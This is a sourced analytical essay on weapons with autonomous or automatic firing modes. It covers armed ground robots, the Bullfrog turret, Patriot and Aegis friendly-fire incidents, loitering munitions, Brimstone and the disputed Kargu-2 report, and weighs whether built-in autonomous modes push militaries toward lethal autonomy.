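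A commander who loses contact with a robot for ninety minutes has an obvious reason to want one that can fight without an operator. But Anisimov reported that in the trials the sights could identify targets only out to about two kilometres, less than the designers had planned, and any targeting software would have had to use the same sights. Removing the operator would have solved the radio problem, but the robot would still have had a poor view of its surroundings and an unreliable gun. Anisimov did not expect such robots to be capable of ordinary combat tasks for another ten to fifteen years.

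Russia accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019 after its developers said they had dealt with the faults. According to Russian descriptions, the robot can follow a set route and detect and track targets, while a person authorises fire. If it has a mode that doesn't require this authorisation, there is no public record of who may select it, what approval they would need or whether anyone used it in Syria. The robot's intended targets include armoured vehicles and infantry, so using such a mode would clearly be lethal autonomy.

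### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more experience with armed ground robots than the wars in Iraq and Syria did. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with drones and ground robots but no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns and others laid or cleared mines. Soldiers still steered the robots and fired their guns remotely.

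In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade reported that it had attacked a dugout with drones and a ground robot carrying explosives. When a second robot approached, the Russian soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators saw it on their video, stopped the attack and guided the soldiers into captivity. A sentry gun like the SGR-A1, which can reportedly recognise raised arms, might not have recognised the sign as a surrender.

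The same brigade later reported that a robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for 45 days, and that soldiers regularly brought it back to recharge and reload. Such a robot does roughly the job of a border turret, but it operates near enemy forces that can jam its link, shell it or attack it with drones. The pressure to automate is therefore stronger than at an air base in the Gulf.

Some Ukrainian gun modules, including those made by the company DevDroid, have software that can detect a target and keep the gun aimed at it while an operator decides whether to fire. These semi-autonomous modules may need only a small software change to fire autonomously. But the best-known accounts of ground robots in combat describe remote operation against soldiers and vehicles. It is unclear whether operators could switch any of these guns to autonomous fire, or which commanders would have to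 agree.

This is moderate evidence that hard fighting does not immediately push armies into lethal autonomy on the ground. It would be stronger if the robots were known to have a working autonomous mode that crews were leaving off. Another possible explanation is that engineers have not spent much time on automatic fire because mud, craters, fallen trees and low-lying radio antennas make it difficult just to get a ground robot into position.

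### The Bullfrog

Bruce Jette, then the US Army's acquisitions chief, had already proposed an order of development much like DODAAM's. In 2019 he called for weapons that could categorise threats, select targets and fire without human involvement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that he imagined a tank turret connected to an AI system that could distinguish a Volkswagen from an infantry fighting vehicle and "shoot it". Developers could add an interface afterwards for any "safety concerns". The software in such a weapon can already select targets and fire by itself, so removing the human approval step requires little engineering.

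The Bullfrog, a gun turret from the American company Allen Control Systems, is now the clearest example of a weapon that may be only one step from autonomous fire. The Marine Corps chose it in July 2026 to shoot down drones (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*). The Marines plan to put it on L-MADIS, an air defence system that is carried by two light vehicles and so far relies heavily on electronic warfare. The Army and Navy already use the Bullfrog.

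The version that has received the most attention weighs 300 pounds without ammunition and uses the M240 machine gun, as MAARS did. It fires up to 850 rounds a minute and has an effective range of 800 metres. Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, notes that the company also makes versions with heavier guns but had not said which one the Marines would get. The company won a separate $1.5 million contract in October 2025 to put the M240 version on two Army combat vehicles.

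TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that the Bullfrog turret detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator, who must approve firing. Mathews (2025) described the same arrangement in Fortune, with software that aims at a drone "so a human can shoot". But Eric B, in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, lists two modes, one autonomous and one semi-autonomous with human authorisation. If that is correct, the Bullfrog is a multi-mode weapon that requires an operator's approval in only one of its modes. The company's emphasis on human approval would then describe how customers use the gun rather than what it can do.

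TechSpot argues that the final button press means little when software has found, followed and recommended the target. That is too strong, because the gun stays silent if the operator does nothing. Still, the approval could become a reflex, and drones leave little time for anything better. A drone flying straight at the gun at 100 km/h covers the 800 metres in

800 / 27.8 ≈ 29 seconds.

If six arrive together, the gun and its operator have less than five seconds for each, including the time to aim and fire. A commander in that position has a much better reason to select autonomous fire than one guarding a fence against people on foot.

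Firing automatically at drones is not in itself lethal autonomy, since nobody is aboard, although stray bullets could hit people on the ground. A change of target is more worrying. TechSpot notes that the Bullfrog switches from aerial to ground targets in company footage, and sees no sign of software that would prevent it from targeting people. An army could therefore approve automatic fire against drones for good reasons and later find that the same gun can fire at a person in the same mode. Two restrictions would have to fail for that to happen, one on the mode and one on the targets, and neither appears to rely on the gun lacking a necessary part.

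There is no public evidence that the Army or the Navy has used the Bullfrog in an autonomous mode. US policy does not by itself rule out such use, because the Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to approve every shot. Price is also a large part of the gun's appeal. The company puts the cost of each kill as low as $10, whereas Sampson reports that American forces have been using interceptors that can cost around $4 million against Iranian drones that can cost around $35,000. The gun may spread widely because of its low cost rather than its autonomy, and whatever modes it contains will spread with it.

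South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are among the Bullfrog's other buyers, according to Sengupta in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*. South Korea developed the Super aEgis II, and the Emirates reportedly bought it and kept a person in control of firing. The settings these two countries choose for the Bullfrog would be informative, particularly if they allow automatic fire at drones but still forbid it against people.

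### Four robots at Fort Knox

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four driverless vehicles hunting for simulated enemy forces as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. One vehicle used satellite images to climb a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it spotted a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away.

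The vehicles came from RACER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to develop vehicles that could drive themselves across difficult terrain. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) also describes earlier work with army engineers on breaching obstacles. Most of the autonomy at Fort Knox was therefore in driving and searching. A person could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

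The trial was semi-autonomous in its use of force, and the targets were simulated. Neither account mentions a mode in which the vehicles could attack without approval. The trial shows that a team of robots can now do most of the work that leads up to an attack, including some that used to put scouts in danger. According to Campbell and Slayton, US European Command had asked for the demonstration to learn whether such vehicles could go ahead of its troops and find enemy forces.

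One operator supervised all four vehicles. That is probably manageable on a quiet range, but a real battle could produce several possible targets at once, some partly hidden and some civilians.

The army is trying out similar machines elsewhere. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes soldiers at Fort Bragg testing in August how unmanned systems could help them breach obstacles. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration in November that combined drone strikes, unmanned ground vehicles and existing missiles.

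## Automatic modes in naval and land air defence

Air defence weapons have had automatic modes since about 1980, so they provide the longest record of how militaries use a setting that lets a machine fire by itself. These weapons generally have a manual mode, which corresponds to semi-autonomous operation, and an automatic mode, which corresponds to supervised autonomous operation. By SIPRI's count, at least 89 militaries use such weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 of them. They fire mainly at missiles, rockets and aircraft, and their crews have far less time to react than a soldier watching a border fence.

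### What each mode leaves to the crew

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. In manual mode, its radar finds and follows a target, but an operator has to authorise firing. In automatic mode, it opens fire on anything that meets its programmed criteria, and the operator can only call off the attack. Lord Astor told the British parliament in 2014 that the Phalanx was a rare case in which a person did not acquire the target, but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This is consistent with the automatic mode if switching the gun to that mode counts as authorisation.

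Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, describes four Aegis modes in *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, the software does progressively more of the preparation, but a person still has to act to launch a missile. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any threat that matches criteria the crew has set, unless a person stops it.

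The Patriot is a land-based missile battery with a radar, several launchers and a control station. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with it for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies what the radar detects, but the battery doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator halts the attack. His main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives the crew few points at which to influence what the software does.

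Operators can select the Patriot's automatic mode at the console, but their superiors' orders determine whether they are allowed to. Bode and Watts point out that the rules of engagement governing this are mostly secret for all three weapons and change with the situation. Outsiders therefore often know that a mode exists but not who could order its use on a given day.

Speed is the main reason for having these modes. Suppose a ship detects a missile at distance *d*, must start firing by the time it is at distance *r*, and has equipment that needs *m* seconds to get from detection to firing. If the missile flies at speed *v*, the time left for a person to think is

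(*d* − *r*) / *v* − *m*.

Bode and Watts give a response time of about six seconds for several short-range weapons in automatic mode. If a ship detects a missile at 9,000 metres and must fire by the time it is 1,500 metres away, a missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 25 seconds to cover that distance. Subtracting the response time leaves a person 19 seconds, or about two if the missile flies at 900 metres per second.

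Ballistic missiles take longer to arrive. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi type and six to seven for another. Crews get only part of that time, and Hawley considers the interception too complex and hurried for a person to control directly. Large salvos make direct control even harder.

### USS Vincennes

In the best-known disaster involving Aegis, people decided to fire, rather than the system firing automatically. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

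The crew of the Vincennes decided to shoot down the airliner while exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner had taken off during the fight from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had chosen not to engage the jet, and the ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire. After that attack, Washington gave captains more freedom to shoot first.

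The airliner appeared on the Vincennes's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. In those four minutes the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent warnings on channels the pilots were probably not listening to. The crew also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing.

Bode and Watts trace that error partly to the way Aegis labelled aircraft. The software had first given the airliner the track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen the landing aircraft's altitude. But the display for the airliner was correct, and an officer who was supposed to check it did not.

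The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, received the same radar data through a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The comparison does not isolate the effect of Aegis, because the Vincennes was also fighting gunboats.

The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that people had to identify the type of aircraft. They named stress as a probable factor. The US Navy then spent seven years researching such errors and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. The Vincennes incident shows that requiring a person's decision does not prevent a terrible mistake, particularly when that person relies on information from a computer. The incident is not evidence that crews hand decisions to an automatic mode when they have one. Automatic fire might not have spared the airliner either, because Aegis could not tell an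 airliner from a fighter.

### How the Patriot's automatic mode came into use

The Patriot's early history closely fits the argument about built-in modes. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once its crew had permission to start, Safeguard's computer carried out most of the engagement. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, when almost nothing friendly would have been in the way, but the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

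The Patriot's designers included an automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency. Early studies, some by Hawley, found that the software handled ambiguous situations poorly. When the US Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

The prohibition lasted until the 1991 Gulf War. The Army had been upgrading the Patriot since 1988 to attack short-range ballistic missiles, and when Iraq launched Scuds, crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army was very pleased with the weapon after the war. According to official figures, the Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the overall figure below 9%, according to Bode and Watts.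 The Army's confidence in automatic mode was therefore based on a success that may have been largely illusory.

The Patriot's automatic mode went unused until war came in 1991 and the Army changed its practice, much as critics of armed robots would predict. It is less certain how much the mode's presence mattered. Semi-automatic operation was too slow for ballistic missiles, so the Army would probably have wanted an automatic mode in 1991 even if the Patriot had never had one. Already having the mode may have saved years of development, but it also meant that the Army adopted one designed for a different kind of war.

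### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would have been heading for the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to launch.

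Reports of the battery's mode are easy to misread. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but connected this to its communications equipment, so the phrase probably means that the battery was working without a link to its headquarters. The British inquiry stated that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person acted on the software's classification.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The order was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing.

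On 2 April a battery's radar picked up what appeared to be a ballistic missile. It was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

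The new precaution had made firing depend on both the launcher's setting and the engagement mode. No missile could launch in either mode while the launcher was on standby. Once the launcher was at ready, semi-automatic mode still required an operator's approval, but automatic mode required nothing more. An order to bring launchers to ready, which would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, was therefore enough to cause a launch in automatic mode. This is the clearest case in the air defence record of an automatic mode killing someone whom nobody had chosen to attack.

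Commanders could have told the batteries to switch to semi-automatic mode after the Tornado, and the MIT slides ask why crews kept using automatic. The slides suggest an answer by comparing the possible costs. Failing to stop a missile might cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. Take 1,000 and 10 as round numbers, and let *p* be the chance that the object on the screen really is a missile. Firing is then the less deadly choice on average when

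1,000*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 1%. A crew that reasons this way will fire at objects that are almost certainly not missiles. The figure of thousands presumably reflects the fear of chemical warheads, and most missiles would have killed far fewer people. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 22%.

### What the inquiries said about training and trust

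The British inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported its findings to parliament, mentioned the aircraft's failed identification equipment, the Patriot's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, but could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists firing doctrine and crew training among the causes. It says crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

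The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered the Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But the operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

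With so many flights and about 60 Patriot units, the board reckoned that there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft. Suppose there were two million, and the chance of a fatal error was one in a million each time. The expected number of shootings would be

2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.

A crew might therefore see the software work correctly for weeks and still be wrong to trust it. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Battery crews also often knew little about what other radars were detecting. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

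Patriot crews were also badly prepared to notice an error. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley also argues that the Army itself caused this. After 1991 it reduced operators' training and the experience it expected of crews, apparently because it assumed that a more automatic weapon needed less skill. Hawley thinks it needs more. An operator who only monitors has little to do for hours, then must understand a complicated situation almost at once. The general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained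 crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has an interest in being proved right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised operators' training and trust in the system, and experiments have found the same automation bias. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. Operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo, and he counts that as a failure too.

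### The reaction after 2003

The US military quickly made automatic fire harder to use. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence, so they needed specific permission for each engagement. This shows that a military can restore approval requirements within days, even during a war, and is good evidence against the idea that militaries can only move towards more autonomy.

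The restriction did little harm at the time, because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for the Patriots to shoot at. Hawley notes that seeking permission would often have taken too long, so the order effectively took the Patriot "out of the fight". Had Iraq kept launching missiles, commanders might have come under strong pressure to relax the order. It was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017, but the Army never removed the automatic mode.

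The Army also added checks before firing and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley reported that the same kinds of error kept appearing in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at the American ships, and the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

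The reported findings of the Navy's investigation cover people and equipment but not firing modes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the finding that the captain's "decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available. The ship's identification equipment had failed, and the people on watch did not know. Its data link had been dropping out, and some of the crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

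The incident therefore resembles Vincennes more than the F/A-18 shooting of 2003. It should not count as a failure of an automatic mode unless the Navy releases evidence that the ship was in one. It does suggest that the problems of 1988 are hard to fix with better displays, since the crew misread what it was seeing even though the Navy had 36 more years of experience with Aegis. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis software.

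### Whether automatic fire became normal

Bode and Watts argue that these weapons have gradually changed what militaries regard as an acceptable role for people. As missiles became faster, engineers added automation in small steps, and operators moved from controlling the weapon to watching it. Militaries came to treat this arrangement as ordinary, though no government announced that a few seconds of supervision was enough. The operator's remaining job is "minimal" but "impossibly complex", because they must notice within seconds that a normally reliable machine has made a mistake. Bode and Watts think real control requires an operator who understands how the weapon selects targets, knows what is happening around it, and has the time and ability to question the machine.

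According to Bode and Watts, since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but nobody defined the phrase. Hawley says a similar requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on how the Army developed or used missile defences, because officials could count "a warm body" at the controls as meeting it. US policy now exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

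Besides Vincennes and the Patriots, Bode and Watts examine the two missile systems that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020. These cases are weaker evidence about modes because the mode is uncertain in both, though Iran's explanation that an operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests that a person fired. Of all the cases, only the F/A-18 shooting clearly involved automatic fire. The cases show that people working with complicated weapons make deadly errors, which is an important part of the thesis, but they don't show that automatic modes caused most of those errors. Because Bode and Watts chose disasters, their cases also cannot show how often supervision works.

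The main reply is that automatic fire has stayed within fairly narrow limits for more than forty years. The Phalanx entered service in 1980, and navies still use it mainly against incoming missiles and aircraft. According to the ICRC, many such weapons are fixed in place, and militaries sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, said in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control. Bode and Watts would see that as a sign of how normal these weapons have become, but it may equally mean that militaries have kept to a sensible limit.

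Requiring a person's approval may also make some defences worse. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives ship self-defence as an example of a task that a weapon can perform better with nobody in the loop. If a missile will arrive before anyone can assess it, requiring approval mainly delays the shot.

This record is fairly strong evidence against the prediction that targets will steadily widen from missiles to individual people. Air defence crews had automatic modes through several wars, and there is no sign that they used them against infantry or crowds. Part of the reason is that radar and software built to find fast objects in the sky are poorly suited to finding people on the ground. An armed ground robot has no such limitation, so its users would have to rely much more on rules.

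Limiting an automatic mode to missiles does not always protect people either. The batteries that destroyed the F/A-18 were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, but the pilot died because the software reported a missile that did not exist.

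## Loitering munitions and missiles that gained or lost an autonomous mode

At least two weapons have partly moved from autonomy toward human control, which suggests that built-in autonomy does not always lead militaries to more of it. Israel followed the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds its own targets, with the Harop, which an operator can guide by video. Britain added a laser seeker to its Brimstone missile, which could already search for tanks by itself, so that a person could choose what it hit. Turkey's Kargu-2 drone is harder to classify. It became famous in 2021 as possibly the first machine to hunt people without an operator, and its manufacturer then stopped calling it autonomous.

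### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Before launch, the crew programs an area to search and the radio frequencies of the radars to attack. The Harpy flies to the area and circles. It can stay in the air for nine hours. If its receiver picks up a matching signal, it dives into the radar without further human decision. If the radar switches off in time, the Harpy abandons the attack and resumes circling. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-class munitions among the weapons in service that can attack without a person triggering each shot.

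The crew decides that enemy radars in the area are fair targets, but the munition selects which one to hit. People usually work at radars, so this is lethal autonomy even though the seeker cannot detect people. The seeker matches only a signal, so a radar that had moved next to a hospital since launch would still match.

The earliest Harpys seem to have attacked only autonomously, so the armies that bought them had no other mode to choose. In the early 2000s IAI developed a data link that let an operator designate targets remotely, as Bode and Watts recount in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). China, India, South Korea and Turkey have bought versions of the Harpy. Outsiders do not know what approval these countries require for a launch, and Bode and Watts could not verify when crews use the autonomous mode.

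IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. Like the Harpy, it can home in on radars, but it also has daylight and thermal cameras that send video to an operator. According to IAI, the operator directs the Harop to a target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. The operator can also call off the attack and try again with the same munition.

IAI says the Harop has a human in the loop but also advertises "autonomous platform operation". The two descriptions are compatible if the second refers only to flying. But some analysts say the Harop homes in on radars autonomously, and Bode and Watts think it may be able to attack without human assessment, even if its users currently keep an operator in charge.

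Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in 2020 shows how hard it is to tell which mode a weapon used. Azerbaijan reportedly flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control towards Armenian air defences. When the Armenians tracked the biplanes with radar, Harops homed in on the signals. An operator may have approved each attack on video, or the Harops may have attacked without approval, as a Harpy would. Published accounts do not settle this or describe what permission the crews needed. Azerbaijan's loitering munitions at first hit mainly radars and missile launchers, and later artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas, but it is often unclear from footage which type of munition was used.

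The Harop is therefore only weak evidence of a retreat from autonomy. IAI did not withdraw the Harpy, and in 2019 it announced a smaller version for targets that are detectable for only a few seconds. Having a human operator also let the Harop attack more kinds of target. A weapon can find a working radar by its transmissions, but a parked truck's shape and heat do not reliably show whose truck it is, so a person has to check. Human control and the range of targets increased together, which the argument about built-in modes does not predict.

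### Brimstone

Brimstone is a clearer case, because Britain changed a missile it already had. The missile is a heavily modified relative of the American Hellfire, designed to attack massed enemy tanks. Slides from the Precision Strike Association (2006), a defence industry group, describe a radar seeker that could detect and classify targets in real time. The missile found a tank by itself, within limits set by instructions that included a target position, the points at which it should start and stop searching, and a setting for self-destruction.

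Those limits have to be generous when the targets are moving. Suppose a column of tanks is driving at 10 metres per second and the crew's information is a minute old when the missile arrives. The tanks could be anywhere within 600 metres of their last known position, an area of

π × 0.6² ≈ 1.1 square kilometres.

Tanks may be the only vehicles in an empty desert, but an Afghan town could have dozens of others. Defense Media Network, a defence publisher, says that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar. It reports that new rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, which made the original missile unusable.

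The manufacturer, MBDA, solved the problem by adding a small laser seeker to the missile's nose alongside the radar. Someone points a laser at the chosen target, and the missile steers towards the reflected light. FlightGlobal reports that the purpose was to reduce targeting errors and collateral damage. Britain keeps its rules of engagement secret, so this account relies on the defence press and the manufacturer, which agree with each other. MBDA's brochure *Brimstone* (2018) advertises operator control as a way to meet "restrictive rules of engagement".

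The sources disagree slightly about the dates. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes that the missile entered service on 31 March 2005 and that the Royal Air Force urgently requested the laser seeker in 2007. Army Technology dates the request to May 2008 and the missile's deployment to Iraq and Afghanistan to 2009, while Defense Media Network says the modified missile entered service in 2008. By any of these dates, the change came within about four years of the missile entering service.

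But Britain did not remove the autonomous mode. MBDA's brochure lists three modes. The first uses the laser alone, for stationary targets that show up poorly on radar. The second combines laser and radar against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. The third is fire-and-forget, and a salvo can attack several targets at once. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) still lists all three and says the missile meets the requirements for Protector, a British drone. According to Janes, the more recent Brimstone 3A also keeps both the laser and radar seekers.

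In Afghanistan, aircrew had a missile with an autonomous mode, but the rules of engagement required a person to designate the target. The targets there were often vehicles and fighters close to civilians. For a war against tank formations, commanders could permit the autonomous mode without any engineering work. CSIS describes a missile that can switch between laser guidance and autonomous targeting, but public sources do not make clear whether aircrew can switch modes in flight or someone must set the mode beforehand.

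### What made it possible to bring a person back

Britain brought a person back because commanders wanted to hit individual vehicles near civilians, and the autonomous missile's radar could not tell which vehicle was which. Fire-and-forget also offered little advantage, because the insurgents had no tank divisions to stop and no air force or heavy air defences to drive the Tornado jets away before a crew could finish guiding a missile. The argument about built-in modes assumes that war pushes militaries towards autonomy, but here it pushed Britain towards human control.

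The modification was also fairly easy because the laser seeker fitted into the existing missile without interfering with the radar, and aircraft or soldiers on the ground could point the laser. An operator also needs time, so a loitering munition suits human control better than a missile defence system does. A Harop can circle for hours while its operator studies the video, whereas a Patriot crew may have a minute to decide.

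These conditions might not hold in a different war. Jamming can cut off a Harop's video, and smoke or cloud can block a laser. A crew under fire may not be able to guide missiles one by one towards twenty tanks. Brimstone shows that a military can restore human control within a few years of adopting an autonomous weapon, but because the missile still has its autonomous mode, the military could reverse that decision much faster.

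### What the UN panel reported about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter that weighs about 7 kilograms and carries a small warhead. It can fly for 30 minutes and reach targets 10 kilometres away. An NPR report carried by KPBS (2021) described it as a drone that users could operate manually or autonomously.

In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's Government of National Accord fight forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The government began an offensive on 27 March and broke out of Tripoli. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document on the arms embargo and other sanctions, discusses the autonomous weapons in two paragraphs. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters.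 The panel gave the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions as examples. It describes the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it calls a "fire, forget and find" capability.

The passage is less definite than the many news stories that took this as the first known attack by an autonomous weapon on people. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone made any particular attack. "Programmed" suggests that someone had prepared the weapons to attack without a data link, but the panel did not identify an occasion when one did so.

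A weapon in semi-autonomous mode can also attack without a data link, either through terminal guidance or by flying to coordinates that an operator entered before launch. The word "find" is the best evidence in the passage for full autonomy, because it suggests a machine that searches for its own target. But it is a single word in a summary, and the panel did not explain how the search worked.

The panel's sentence about data links may not have been mainly about the Kargu-2. The panel did not specify which munitions it meant, and its list of weapons that reached the government's side also includes a Harpy, which can find a radar without an operator.

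The panel did not establish any deaths either. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed this out soon after the story broke. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "significant casualties" in the second paragraph. A Verge article reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook applies the phrase to Haftar's forces, but the panel applied it to their Pantsir S-1 air defence systems. Some of the systems' crews may well have died, but the panel credited armed drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating the systems.

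### STM's denial, and why outsiders could not settle the matter

STM denied that the Kargu-2 had made autonomous attacks in Libya. In June 2021 its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". The following month, the company said the drone's autonomy was for navigation only.

Bode and Watts found that before the panel's findings became public, STM had promoted "both autonomous and manual modes". A 2018 video described the Kargu-2 as an autonomous attack drone and appeared to show it detecting and striking a stationary pickup truck. Later material no longer described the drone as "autonomous" and stressed that an operator carries out the strike, although it still mentioned automatic target recognition. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its language rather than the drone.

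That seems right, but it does not show that the early advertisements were accurate. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy in 2018 and a reputation to protect in 2021. Even the video is ambiguous, because STM also promised that users could fire and forget by entering the target's coordinates, in which case a person would have chosen where to strike. The denial is also ambiguous, because pressing a button could mean switching on a search, though the more natural reading is that it means approving a particular truck.

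The wreckage would not have shown which mode the drone was in, since a burnt-out truck looks the same whichever mode was used, and the explosion would probably have destroyed any record on board. If someone had monitored the radio link and detected no signal during the last minute, that would be evidence against manual steering, but it would not show who or what chose the truck.

Investigators would need the mission file, the control station's records, the software version or a truthful account from the operator. The panel appears to have had none of these. The pandemic restricted its travel, and Turkey did not give it detailed answers about arms supplies. A footnote cites confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media for its whole account of the changing military balance, but does not link any of them to the claim about autonomous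 weapons. Gaps like this are one reason for proposals that militaries record which mode a weapon was in.

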